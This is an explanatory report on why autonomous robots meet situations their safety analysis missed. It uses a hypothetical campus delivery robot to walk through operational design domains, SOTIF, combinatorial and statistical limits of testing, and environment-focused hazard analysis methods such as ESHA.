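# Unanticipated interactions between autonomous robots and their environment

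## What an unanticipated interaction is

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses, decides and moves without direct human control. Examples include self-driving cars, drones and the small wheeled robots that deliver parcels and meals along pavements. Most factory robots work behind fences in halls kept lit, dry and clear of visitors, but a robot on a street or in a hospital corridor has to cope with whatever is there. An interaction is any event in which the robot affects, or is affected by, a person, an object or a feature of its surroundings. An interaction is unanticipated if the robot's safety analysis did not include it at the time it occurred, either because nobody had listed the thing involved or because nobody had listed that combination of things.

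In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot is crossing a university campus towards dusk in November. The paving is still wet from rain an hour ago. The sun is low behind the robot, so it normally wouldn't shine into the forward-facing camera. But last week builders fitted a glass door in the building ahead, and it reflects the sunlight straight into the camera. A child steps off the grass in front of the robot.

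These conditions are all ordinary. Paving gets wet, the sun goes down every day, builders replace doors, and children on a campus walk where they like. The developers may well have tested the robot on wet paving, in low sun and around children, but they have not tested it on wet paving while glare from a door installed in the past month dazzles it and a child stands three metres away.

A hypothetical example shows why that matters. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second, a fast walk, and uses its camera to detect people. If *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before braking starts and *a* is the deceleration, the robot travels *vt* during the delay and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking. Suppose the delay is 0.5 seconds normally and 0.9 seconds in glare, and the deceleration is 2 m/s² on dry paving and 1.25 m/s² on wet paving.

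| Conditions | Before braking | While braking | Total | Child 3 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, no glare | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | Robot stops 1.0 m short |
| Wet, no glare | 1.0 m | 1.6 m | 2.6 m | Robot stops 0.4 m short |
| Dry, glare from the door | 1.8 m | 1.0 m | 2.8 m | Robot stops 0.2 m short |
| Wet, glare from the door | 1.8 m | 1.6 m | 3.4 m | Robot hits the child at about 1 m/s |

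A tester who tried the wet paving and the glare on separate days would pass this robot both times. The glare itself requires both the low sun and the door. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes the same pattern in obstacle layouts, where an object in one spot may be a hazard only if other objects are in certain other spots.

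### Where the surroundings get in

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains how to argue that an autonomous system is safe. It models the system as a loop of four steps: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. The surroundings can disrupt any of these steps.

Sensing fails when the right signal never reaches the sensor. In one of the York examples, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) may not detect a door made of translucent material. Understanding is the step where software turns raw readings into something like "person, three metres ahead, moving left", and on the campus the glare delays that step. Deciding means choosing among options. A robot with an object in its path can carry on, carry on more slowly, steer round it, or stop and wait.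 Acting depends on the ground, since wheels slip on a wet floor and the robot brakes less than its software expects. Each action changes what the sensors pick up next, and an error in one pass round the loop carries over into the next.

Distinguishing between what a robot understands and what it decides helps to identify the different ways it can fail. Hawkins and colleagues have analysts set out, for every decision point, what is really there, what the robot's internal picture contains, and which option the robot takes. The most obvious failure occurs when an object is present, the picture lacks it, and the robot carries on. A car at a roundabout that registers a cyclist who does not exist may also stop for no reason, and the driver behind may run into it. An automatic insulin pump can correctly register that a patient's blood sugar has risen and still leave the dose unchanged, so better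 sensors, however good, would not remove the whole problem.

### The conditions on paper

Designers write down the conditions in which a robot is meant to work on its own, called its operational design domain (ODD) or, in the York guidance, its operational domain model. These conditions may include geography, weather and time of day, and the designers commit to making the robot handle them. For example, Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) explain in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* that a robot whose ODD includes night-time must detect and correctly classify objects in poor light.

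An unanticipated interaction can happen within a robot's stated operating conditions. If the delivery robot's ODD is "paved campus paths, daylight and dusk, dry or wet but no snow, pedestrians present", everything in the example falls inside it. Real machines have also gone wrong well within their stated conditions. Thieme and colleagues cite a driverless taxi in San Francisco that stopped on streetcar tracks in September 2022 and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes, until an employee came and moved it.

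Part of the difficulty is deciding how finely to describe the environment. An ODD that lists only "doors" doesn't distinguish wooden doors from glass ones, and one that lists only "people" doesn't distinguish adults, whom a slow robot might bruise, from small children, whose bones it might break. But each extra distinction multiplies the combinations, until there are too many to analyse. Hawkins and colleagues offer no formula for the right level of detail. They advise developers to revisit it as they learn more, which is probably the best anyone can do.

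The terms "triggering condition" and "hazardous scenario" build on the ODD. A triggering condition is a condition in the surroundings that exposes a weakness in a robot even though no part has broken. Hodge and colleagues treat it as a set of parameters. This suits the campus case, where wet paving and sun reflected at that angle trigger the failure only together. A hazardous scenario combines a task, a state of the environment and a decision by the robot that can lead to harm. Here, the robot is following its planned path, a child is in that path on wet paving with the sun reflected in the door, and the robot holds its speed. The York format leaves out the robot's internal picture, on the grounds that a wrong picture is only a supposed cause of the failure.

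A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Because the argument is specific to that use and environment, one made about the campus in October does not automatically hold after a new door is added.

### When nothing is broken

If a robot hits a child, investigators may take the robot apart and find every component in order, which would not be the case if a snapped brake cable had caused the accident.

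Carmakers have different standards for the two problems. ISO 26262 deals with "functional safety", meaning the risk from faults in electrical and electronic systems. It assumes that the function would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without such faults, for instance because software cannot perceive the surroundings correctly or copes badly with varied conditions. It calls its goal "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes functional safety as looking inward at malfunctioning components, and SOTIF as also requiring a look outward, at what sensors and perception software can and cannot do.

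A design can be inadequate in two ways. Its specification may have a gap, or its technology may not perform well enough. ISO's draft standard, *Road vehicles* (2021), illustrates a gap with a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because nobody specified them. The campus robot has both problems, since nobody wrote a requirement about reflected sunlight and its brakes are weak on wet stone. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) points out that such weaknesses lead to hazards only in particular scenarios. A robot can therefore have one for months without anyone noticing.

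ISO separates bad specifications from faults because they need different measures, though it grants that a reader could see a bad specification as a kind of fault. The distinction seems right, because a new brake cable fixes a snapped one, but replacing all the campus robot's parts with identical new ones would change nothing.

ISO wrote the standard for series-production road vehicles, excluding mopeds, so a robot on a campus path is probably outside its scope. But little of the reasoning is specific to roads, and Hodge and colleagues apply it to autonomous systems in general.

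### Known or unknown, safe or unsafe

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) numbers the four resulting areas as follows. The campus cases use the distances worked out above.

| Area | Scenario | On the campus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A child steps out 3 m ahead on dry paving, with no glare |
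| 2 | Known, hazardous | A child steps out 2 m ahead on wet paving |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A child steps out 3 m ahead on wet paving, with the sun in the new door |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | The same wet paving and the same glare, with nobody in the way |

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. Engineers can test the known hazards in Area 2 directly, but they have to search for the unknown hazards in Area 3 by driving long distances or running many varied simulations. Hodge and colleagues therefore tie verification (checking the system against stated requirements) to Area 2 and validation (finding out whether it is safe in the conditions it will face) to Area 3.

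Whether a scenario is "known" depends on what the developers know at the time, so a scenario can move from one area to another. The campus collision starts in Area 3 and moves to Area 2 once somebody records it. If the team then limits the robot to 1.5 metres per second on wet paving in low sun, the stopping distance with glare falls from 3.4 metres to 2.25 metres, and the scenario moves to Area 1.

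Area 4 matters because uneventful trips can make the robot seem safer than it is. The robot may pass the dazzling door fifty times with nobody in the way, and every trip adds to a reassuring record.

### Foreseen, missed and unforeseeable

People tend to call any surprising accident "unforeseeable". That lumps together three cases that deserve different treatment.

In the first case, the developers foresaw the situation but handled it badly. For example, they may have expected the robot to encounter children on wet paving but set its top speed from braking tests on dry ground. This is a design error, not an unanticipated interaction as defined above.

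Other situations were foreseeable, but the developers missed them. The glass door is an example, since the York guidance uses see-through doors as an illustration and anybody who asked the university's buildings office would have heard about the new one. Competent people do miss such things. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes how a team at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory analysed a proposed robot waiter in six sessions in 2011, using an established list of prompts such as "omission", "early" and "late". The prompts turned up many internal errors, but the only outside features they brought up were those the waiter needed for serving drinks. They did not bring up other things that could plausibly be in the room now and then, which are the source of what the team named non-mission interactions. Dogramadzi and colleagues worry that such lists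 look complete and that a manufacturer may assume they are.

The remaining interactions are not reasonably foreseeable, but where this category begins depends on how one describes the event. According to the Bristol account, hazard analysis can aim to cover every *type* of hazard but not every instance. A careful team could have written down the type "glare delays the detection of a child when braking is poor", but no team would have written down the instance "this door, at this angle, at ten to four on this afternoon". It seems fairer to hold a manufacturer to the broader description, and under that description the campus collision was foreseeable.

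Whether an interaction could have been anticipated matters legally because the law does not require perfect safety. In Britain, according to a 2014 summary by Dogramadzi and colleagues, who are roboticists, makers must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. When harm occurs, a maker must show that nobody could have foreseen it, that the missing precautions were not reasonably practicable, or that the harm lay outside the scope of its responsibility. The standard is objective, so a start-up cannot plead inexperience.

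A team that foresaw the wet paving cannot use the first defence, because its own records show that it knew of the hazard. It could argue only that a lower speed limit was impracticable, which would be hard to show. The first defence is also unlikely to help a team that overlooked the glass door, because it applies only to what the team could not reasonably have foreseen, and simply failing to foresee the door is not enough.

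The Bristol paper singles out foreseeability and scope as the two tests that are difficult for mobile robots. On scope, the ISO draft offers a workable line for misuse. Designers are responsible for handling a user who accidentally blocks a sensor by opening a car door, but not a driver who fits a fake hand to fool the "hands on wheel" detector. On the campus, they would presumably be responsible for handling a student who rests a bag on the robot's lid, but not one who paints over its camera.

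Engineers sort the cases by remedy instead of blame. A hazard that the team foresaw but handled badly calls for a better design and a new test. A hazard that the team missed also calls for a review of the method of analysis, because a method that missed the glass door has probably missed other hazards. Engineers cannot prepare a specific fix for an unforeseeable hazard, so the robot needs some general ability to cope. They have to address these hazards even where the law does not, since a collision that nobody could have foreseen injures the child just as badly. Hawkins and colleagues give scenarios that nobody identified as one reason why resilience, the ability to adapt safely to unplanned events, matters so much in these systems.

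What counts as unanticipated also changes with experience. After one campus reports that glare from a glass door blinded a robot's sensors, another manufacturer will find it hard to claim that the same accident was unforeseeable.

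## Why the list of situations cannot be completed

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) argues that developers can never complete the list of situations to test, whether the machine is a self-driving car or a hospital delivery robot. Adding the campus collision and every other situation anyone can think of would, by this argument, still leave the list incomplete. The paper gives five reasons in one paragraph of its introduction, without data, and some are much better than others.

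### Five reasons, tested

People invent things after the robot is finished, and its owners may not install the updates that would deal with them. However hard the developers work, they can't list an object that doesn't exist yet. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, add that the operating environment can shift into conditions that nobody considered, as the campus did when the builders fitted the glass door. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, raise the possibility that the robot itself causes the change. For example, children might learn that the robot always stops for them and start jumping in front of it for fun. But a new object won't necessarily cause a problem. A robot that stops for anything solid in its way can cope with a new model of pushchair.

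Developers also leave out unlikely events to save time and money, and rely on something else, such as help from people nearby, to deal with them. This means that lists will be incomplete, but not that completing them is impossible. It is also an odd reason to call an event unpredicted, because a team that considered an event and left it out did predict it, and has to defend that decision.

Makers of successful robots sell them all over the world, including in places they know little about. A maker can avoid this problem by selling only in places it has studied, though that may take a lot of work. Koopman, drawing on about 30 years of work on self-driving car safety, gives examples of local knowledge in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, such as knowing that families walk to worship on Friday evenings and that students race across a busy road from the bus just before classes start.

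Criminals and hackers attack systems through weaknesses that developers did not prepare for, and through ones that developers knew about but left alone. Marron and colleagues' definition of weaknesses covers only the first kind. Unlike the weather, an attacker searches for the conditions that make a robot fail, such as a particular angle of light, and can then reproduce them at will. A combination that would arise by chance once a century could therefore happen tomorrow, so its rarity offers little protection.

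The remaining reason, which can be quantified, is that the conditions around a robot combine in more ways than anyone can check.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a team describes each trip by 12 conditions, such as how wet the paving is, how high the sun is and what type of door is nearby. If each condition has five possible values, there are 5¹², or 244,140,625, combinations.

At one minute per test, one simulator would need 464 years to run them all. Ten thousand simulators would need 17 days, so a rich company might manage this many tests. But 12 conditions describe a campus only crudely, and with eight more, ten thousand simulators would need about 18,000 years. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that testing every combination takes too much time and money even within a given ODD, which leaves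 testers to concentrate on typical ones.

Pairwise testing is a common shortcut. Testers combine every value of each condition at least once with every value of every other condition, assuming that most failures need no more than two conditions to coincide. Twelve conditions with five values each form 66 pairs of conditions, and each of these has 25 pairs of values, for a total of 1,650. Each test covers 66 pairs of values. Covering them all takes at least 25 tests, and a careful arrangement does it in 45.

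That greatly reduces the number of tests, but they can miss problems that arise only when three conditions coincide. The same 12 conditions have 27,500 triples of values, and each test covers 220, so 45 tests cover at most 9,900. At least 64% of the triples are never tested.

Even if the campus team puts a child three metres ahead of the robot in every test, the collision requires wet paving, low sun and a glass door together. A pairwise set will include every two of these conditions, but perhaps without the third: wet paving and low sun beside a wooden door, low sun and a glass door on dry paving, and a glass door and wet paving at noon. By the distances worked out earlier, the robot stops in time in all of these tests.

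Koopman gives a driving example with a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and someone is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on how the three relate to each other.

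A tester can move up to triples, which takes at least 125 tests, or to groups of four, which takes at least 625. It is hard to know where to stop. Testing larger groups also doesn't help with a condition that nobody listed. If the team forgot about doors, the robot could pass all 244 million tests and still hit the child.

However, the raw count exaggerates the danger. Many combinations are harmless, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a rare case is not necessarily difficult, even if it never came up during development. Other combinations hardly ever happen. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) analysed recordings from motion sensors worn by two people and sorted them by 14 activities, six ranges of tilt and three levels of intensity. Only 78 of the 252 possible combinations appeared. A better measure of the danger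 is how often a working robot meets a dangerous combination that is new to its developers.

### The heavy tail

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) shows why completing the list depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. Two hypothetical fleets of robots each meet one unsafe surprise per 10,000 hours. One fleet faces 10 kinds of surprise and the other faces 100,000, with all kinds equally likely within each fleet. Engineers permanently fix each kind once they have seen it.

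| | Fleet with 10 kinds | Fleet with 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for any one kind | 100,000 hours | 1 billion hours |
| Kinds repaired after 1 million hours | Almost certainly all | About 0.1% |
| Surprises after that | Almost certainly none | One per 10,010 hours |

The two fleets start out equally dangerous. After a million hours, one has almost no surprises, while the other runs only ten hours longer between surprises than it did at the start. The second fleet would need 693 million hours to halve its rate of surprises, which is 79 years for a thousand robots running day and night. In Koopman's own example, which uses miles, there are 100,000 kinds of surprise and one surprise occurs per million miles. A billion miles of testing lowers that rate to one per 1.01 million miles.

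Real fleets probably face a mixture of common and rare kinds of surprise. A distribution has a heavy tail when its rare kinds, each of them negligible, together make up a large share of the total. Suppose half of a fleet's surprises come from 10 common kinds and half from 100,000 rare ones. After a million hours, the engineers have dealt with nearly all the common kinds, and the rate of surprises has halved. It then levels off at about one per 20,000 hours, although a plot of the earlier decline might have led someone to expect it to reach zero. Koopman calls this a testing ceiling.

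An incomplete list of situations is a problem for the method behind ISO 21448, in which developers find triggering conditions and fix them one after another. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there is a heavy tail of rare hazards, finding enough of the unknown ones may cost too much, even if all the evidence about the known ones looks good.

The arithmetic is optimistic because it assumes that every repair succeeds. Koopman doubts that assumption for cars that use one large learned system for everything from camera input to steering. He cites a *WIRED* report from March 2026 about a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help the robotaxi company Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) also describe a "pesticide paradox" in testing, in which debugging a system until it passes a set of tests removes only the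 bugs those tests can find.

In another respect, the arithmetic is too pessimistic, because one repair may fix thousands of kinds of surprise at once. Better brakes on the campus robot would prevent every surprise that depends on weak braking, whatever caused the glare, so the 100,000 kinds are not really separate.

How heavy the tail is in practice remains uncertain, and Koopman's 2018 slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that a simple heavy-tailed formula fits risky driving behaviour very well, but the formula describes how extreme behaviour gets, not how many kinds of surprise exist. Tech Brew (2026) notes that many robotaxi mishaps aren't edge cases, because they involve relatively common situations such as passing a school bus. A fleet that still has trouble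 with such situations can improve a good deal before it reaches any limit set by rare ones.

### Estimating what testing has missed

When a robot has had no collisions so far, a team can use the rule of three to estimate how high its collision rate might still be. If the chance of a collision on each trip is *p*, the chance of *N* trips without one is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*N*, which is the upper bound at 95% confidence. A robot that has made 3,000 trips without a collision may therefore still have a collision rate as high as one in 1,000.

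Ruling out rare events therefore takes a lot of testing. Koopman's slides recommend testing for three to ten times the distance in which one mishap is expected. For a rate of one critical mishap per 100 million miles, the rule of three gives the lower end of that range, 300 million miles, provided that no mishap occurs during testing.

The rule holds only if every trip carries the same risk, the trips are independent, and somebody would notice a collision. It also applies only to trips like those already made. The fifty uneventful passes of the dazzling door therefore give an upper bound of 6% on the collision risk per pass only when nobody is in the way.

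Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses a log of past events to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. This works because an event picked at random from the log, if it had come last, would have been new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the log.

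Suppose a delivery fleet has logged 400 calls for help, and 12 kinds of problem have each occurred exactly once. The chance that the next call concerns a new kind of problem is about 12/400, or 3%. If a call comes every 100 hours, a new kind should appear about every 3,300 hours.

Engineers can use the same formula to tell the two hypothetical fleets apart, but only if they keep logging each kind of situation after the robot can handle it. Each fleet would then log about 100 surprising situations in a million hours. In the fleet with 10 kinds, each kind appears about ten times, so the estimate is close to zero. In the other fleet, almost every entry is the only one of its kind, so the estimate is close to 100%.

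Good–Turing estimation requires independent events from a fixed distribution and a consistent rule for deciding whether two events are of the same kind. When Pal and colleagues sorted the same 1,533 recordings more finely, from 14 kinds to 44 and then 78, the estimated share of situations with too little data rose. A team in a hurry to launch could therefore lower its estimate by grouping different events into one broad kind, such as "glare".

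A tester could also check the estimated chance of an unseen kind of failure every week and stop testing at the first low estimate. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) construct an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the tester checks. They tried it on records of AI agents that write software, not on robots. With perfect labelling of failures, certifying that the chance of an unseen kind of failure in the next session was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. They also note that no amount of testing fixed in advance is enough for every system, because failures in some systems can be spread across so many rare kinds that the chance stays near 100%.

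Neither formula holds after an unknown change in the environment. Once the builders fit the glass door, the 3,000 safe trips no longer represent the conditions on campus. Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the chance of failure can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, since past trials carry no information about the next one. A known change is easier to handle. If it rained on a tenth of the test trips and will rain on four tenths of the winter trips, the team can count each rainy trip four times and each dry one as two thirds of a trip. But the team can't give extra weight to trips past a glass door if the robot never made any.

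Software updates cause the same problem. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every update, perhaps one a week, may invalidate earlier experience. Strictly applied, this resets *N* to zero. Developers whose fleet makes 3,000 trips between updates could never claim a collision rate below one in 1,000 from the current version alone. The Good–Turing log has a similar problem, because the new version may fail in situations that went unrecorded because the old one handled them. Developers can argue, often correctly, that an update barely changed the robot's behaviour, but they need separate evidence for this.

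Surprises can also be related rather than independent. According to *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis stalled during a power cut in San Francisco. Those stalls are closer to one surprise than to hundreds of separate ones.

### Narrower conditions and broader classes

A developer might reply that a robot only has to handle the conditions in its operational design domain (ODD). Narrowing the ODD reduces the number of combinations as fast as adding conditions increases it. If the team holds four of the 12 conditions constant, 390,625 combinations remain, and one simulator could run them all in about nine months.

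Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) works very well where people physically control the surroundings. Leahy and colleagues call a robot in an assembly plant automated, not autonomous, because the plant is so strictly controlled that engineers can predict everything the robot will do. On a campus, rain can fall even if the ODD specifies "dry paving only", so the robot still has to notice a shower that begins halfway through a delivery and respond sensibly.

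Motorways are an intermediate case. Marko and colleagues think that designers can identify the typical conditions and objects on a motorway with high confidence, but might overlook cyclists and pedestrians because the law keeps them off. The chance of meeting something unknown is considerably higher in city traffic. Koopman and Fratrik (2019) say in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* that confining a car to a mapped area is not enough there. Their list of things a car may meet, which ends with the question "Is there anything we missed?", includes street festivals, funeral processions, endangered species and low-flying aircraft.

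Some researchers instead use statistics to narrow the conditions. According to *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), Nakamura and colleagues calculated a "reasonably foreseeable" range covering 99% of the distribution for situations such as another car cutting in. They treated the parameters as independent, but parameters often change together, as low sun and failing daylight do, so other researchers have proposed methods that drop this assumption. Even if the parameters were independent, 12 parameters that each stay in range 99% of the time would all be in range only 89% of the time.

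A more promising reply is to list broad classes of situation instead of individual ones. Koopman himself agrees, in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), that it helps to generalise from road data to classes of unusual situation. For example, at 2 metres per second on wet paving, the campus robot stops in time for a child three metres ahead if it starts braking within 0.7 seconds, whether a glass door, a puddle or a polished van caused the delay. Its developers need only set a limit on the delay and make the robot slow down whenever it can't meet that limit.

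Somebody still has to show that the camera and its software detect a child within 0.7 seconds, or that the robot can tell when they won't. Whether they can show this depends on all the conditions that the class was supposed to make irrelevant. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones, and a class called "people" would not have solved that problem.

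Marron and colleagues define an object as unexpected if the system has no class for it, or has a class but can't match the object to it at the time. They suggest classifying things by their properties, so that a robot could treat a snake as dangerous without knowing what a snake is. This works well for strange objects that the sensors detect clearly, but helps much less with objects they miss.

Koopman was once driving towards a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. There seemed to be room to drive between them, but something looked odd, so he slowed down. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see. A robot with a rule to stop for anything solid in its path would probably have driven into the leash.

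## Finding interactions in advance by expert analysis

Developers who can't list every situation still have to decide which ones to design for. They usually begin with hazard analysis, in which a team works through a description of the system and asks what could go wrong and who could get hurt. The team can do this before anyone has built a robot, while the design is still easy to change.

Most methods give the team a short list of prompts, or guidewords. In HAZOP (hazard and operability studies), which began in the chemical industry, the team combines each flow into or out of the system with words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". For example, "reverse" and "flow" suggest liquid running backwards through a pipe, and the team works out what would happen if it did. This suits a chemical plant, where the designers chose what each pipe connects to, but it suits a campus robot less well because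 nobody chooses what the robot will meet.

### A robot waiter on paper

Dogramadzi and colleagues analysed the hazards of the robot waiter but overlooked most of the room around it. They were helping to develop ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots that includes a list of common hazards, and they hoped to find more for the list. They specified the waiter without planning to build it, and split its job into tasks, such as waiting for a customer, taking an order, fetching the drink and delivering it. They assumed that the floor is flat, that drinks come in lidded cups or bottles, and that spills at the bar never reach the main floor.

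They then examined the tasks using the six guidewords of SHARD, a software analysis method from the University of York. "Omission" means that a function doesn't happen when it should, and "commission" that it happens when it shouldn't. "Early" and "late" concern timing. "Coarse" means an obviously wrong value, and "subtle" a wrong value that looks plausible. For the task of picking up a drink, they listed under "omission" an arm that fails to move, which is annoying but harmless. They also listed a gripper that holds the cup too weakly and drops it, and a storage door that stays shut while the arm smashes into it, leaving sharp pieces on the floor. Entries like these led to sensible requirements, such as proximity sensors on the arm.

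The problem emerged during the team's discussions rather than from the finished table. The analysts couldn't judge how serious a failure was without knowing what was near the robot. For example, a robot waiter that crosses the room too fast because of a motor fault might knock over a chair or a child. All six guidewords describe faults in the robot's own functions, so none of them prompts an analyst to consider what is nearby.

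Dogramadzi and colleagues therefore separated mission interactions from non-mission interactions. Mission interactions are part of the robot's task, such as handing a drink to the customer who ordered it. Non-mission interactions fall outside it, but the robot must survive them or handle them safely. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) gives the examples of a hole in the café floor, a child who isn't ordering anything and a guide dog.

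Developers can anticipate non-mission interactions. A guide dog has nothing to do with serving drinks, but a team that has worked out what the robot should do around one has anticipated that interaction. Non-mission interactions often go unanticipated because developers tend to start from a description of the task, which doesn't include things like guide dogs.

The Bristol team came to suspect that non-mission interactions make up most of what an autonomous robot has to handle, and that this distinguishes it from an automatic machine. A driverless train, for example, only has to run the service, because the railway's builders keep other things off the track or have people watch for them. The team based this idea on discussions of one imaginary robot waiter and did not count interactions. But if the idea is right, designing for dogs, holes and children will cost more than designing for serving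 drinks, and a developer might do better to build a simpler machine and pay somebody to supervise it.

### Surveying the surroundings

The Bristol team responded by devising Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), which starts from the robot's surroundings. Analysts carry it out before a conventional analysis of internal failures. Since nobody can list everything a robot might meet, they work through categories based on how things would appear to its sensors and think of examples for each. The campus examples below are hypothetical.

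| Group | Categories | Campus examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, anything else | Courtyard, wet paving, glass door, low sun |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Points, lines, surfaces, and volumes that are fixed, movable or moving without purpose | Ground-level lamp, hosepipe, spilt food, bench, wheelie bin, rolling football |
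| Agents, which move with a purpose | Automatic machines, other robots, animals, humans | Automatic barrier, robot mower, dog, child |

Some of the categories are unintuitive. In the Bristol team's list for a care home, washing machines count as points, apparently because a robot would perceive them as sources of noise, and the edge of a staircase counts as a line.

The analysts then fill in a worksheet with a row for each item, recording how the robot normally interacts with it, how that could go wrong, what would follow, and what would make it safer. For the staircase, the care-home analysts considered a wheeled robot that fails to notice the stairs or takes them for a wall, and might then fall on somebody. They proposed three kinds of remedy. Inherent measures, such as a gate at the top of the stairs, require no action from the robot. Safeguards are active functions, such as stopping when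 a downward-facing sensor detects a drop. Instructions tell users that the robot can't climb. The analysts also proposed a care home without stairs, which would work but requires the building to suit the robot.

### The Bristol trials

Dogramadzi and colleagues first tried ESHA with outsiders at a workshop in September 2011. Four people spent less than two hours analysing the robot waiter. They considered water and broken glass on the floor, which could make the robot slip and fall, and a doorstep that could tip it onto someone. The earlier analysis had assumed that spills at the bar would stay there.

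The four analysts came up with many safety requirements but needed the authors' help to finish. They found the column for details of how an interaction fails hard to fill in, so they left it out. One workshop session became "a little chaotic" because the instructions didn't make clear that analysts should finish one row before starting the next. The authors worried that analysts who jumped between rows would overlook things.

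Another group at the workshop analysed a search-and-rescue robot. The group listed hazards such as fires, exposed cables and sheer drops, and proposed inventive ways to stop the robot falling, including hooks on its back and a long body with most of the weight in the middle. Participants said the method made them think about issues they might otherwise have ignored. But none of the researchers or supervisors knew enough about rescue work to be confident they had found the right hazards.

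The most extensive trial, in 2012, was a master's project on a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. The student produced a long list by brainstorming rather than by visiting a care home. It included salty air near the coast, spilt beads, people on stretchers and children playing with the robot. The paper acknowledges that an expert might dispute some of the assumptions behind the entries, and that a commercial product would need a proper survey.

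These trials show that people can use ESHA to think about a robot's surroundings, but not how many hazards it misses or whether it finds more than another method would. The waiter trial comes closest to a comparison, but different people analysed the robot for different lengths of time, and nobody compared their lists with what happens in a real café. Later workshops, including one at the European Robotics Forum in 2020, drew more praise, but Harper and Caleb-Solly describe it as anecdotal. Most of the participants were robotics researchers and students, not safety specialists.

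Harper and Caleb-Solly also admit that nobody had derived the categories from first principles, so there was no proof that they cover everything. They looked for such a proof in formal ontology, which classifies the kinds of things that exist and how they relate. After comparing four frameworks, they chose the Unified Foundational Ontology and planned to modify it. It divides individual things into those that persist, such as a door, and those that happen, such as a collision. They judged this division incomplete. They also wanted to add boundaries that exist only by convention, such as the line between two rooms at an open doorway. Such a line has no physical shape to categorize, but people may behave differently on either side of it.

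Their plan had three layers: one for basic kinds of things, one for a domain such as roads, and one for an application such as driverless vehicles. They expected to complete the first layer but thought the second and third would have gaps. For example, the list of road parts, such as junctions, bends and straight sections, is short, but the list of roads that engineers can build from them may be long. They thought the plan would still help because analysts would at least know where the gaps were.

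### From surroundings to decisions

With ESHA, analysts list the things a robot may meet. In Stage 2 of the York guidance, Hawkins and colleagues ask analysts to work out what the robot might decide to do about those things. They also tell analysts to include non-mission interactions, citing the Bristol work.

The analysts first choose where a scenario starts and ends. For the campus robot, the scenario might start when somebody loads a parcel and end at the library door. The analysts then break it into steps. Some steps are understanding points, where the robot needs information. The analysts phrase these as yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there an obstacle in the planned path?" Other steps are decision points, where the robot has to choose. The analysts also mark every step that may involve something in the operational domain model.

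At each decision point, analysts combine what is really there, what the robot believes is there, and what it could do. Two real states, two believed states and four options make 16 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues' worked example of an object in a robot's path covers nine of these. The following table covers all 16 for the delivery robot and a child.

| Really there | Robot believes | Carry on | Slow down | Steer round | Stop and wait |
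|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Child | Collision | Slower collision | Safe | May block the path |
| Child | Nothing | Collision | Slower collision | No reason to steer | May block the path |
| Nothing | Child | Safe | Delay | Needless swerve | Needless stop, and a cyclist behind may hit the robot |
| Nothing | Nothing | Safe | Delay | No reason to steer | May block the path |

The table makes analysts consider more than the obvious failure, in which the robot doesn't notice the child, but some entries rule out too much. Hawkins and colleagues mark steering round an unnoticed object as "not possible", since the robot doesn't know there is anything to avoid, but the robot might steer into the child while avoiding a puddle.

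"Stop and wait" is more misleading, because it looks like a nuisance at worst. In the campus collision, the robot recognises the child and correctly decides to stop, but the glare has delayed it, so it still hits the child. A yes-or-no entry for the robot's belief cannot show that the belief was correct but came too late.

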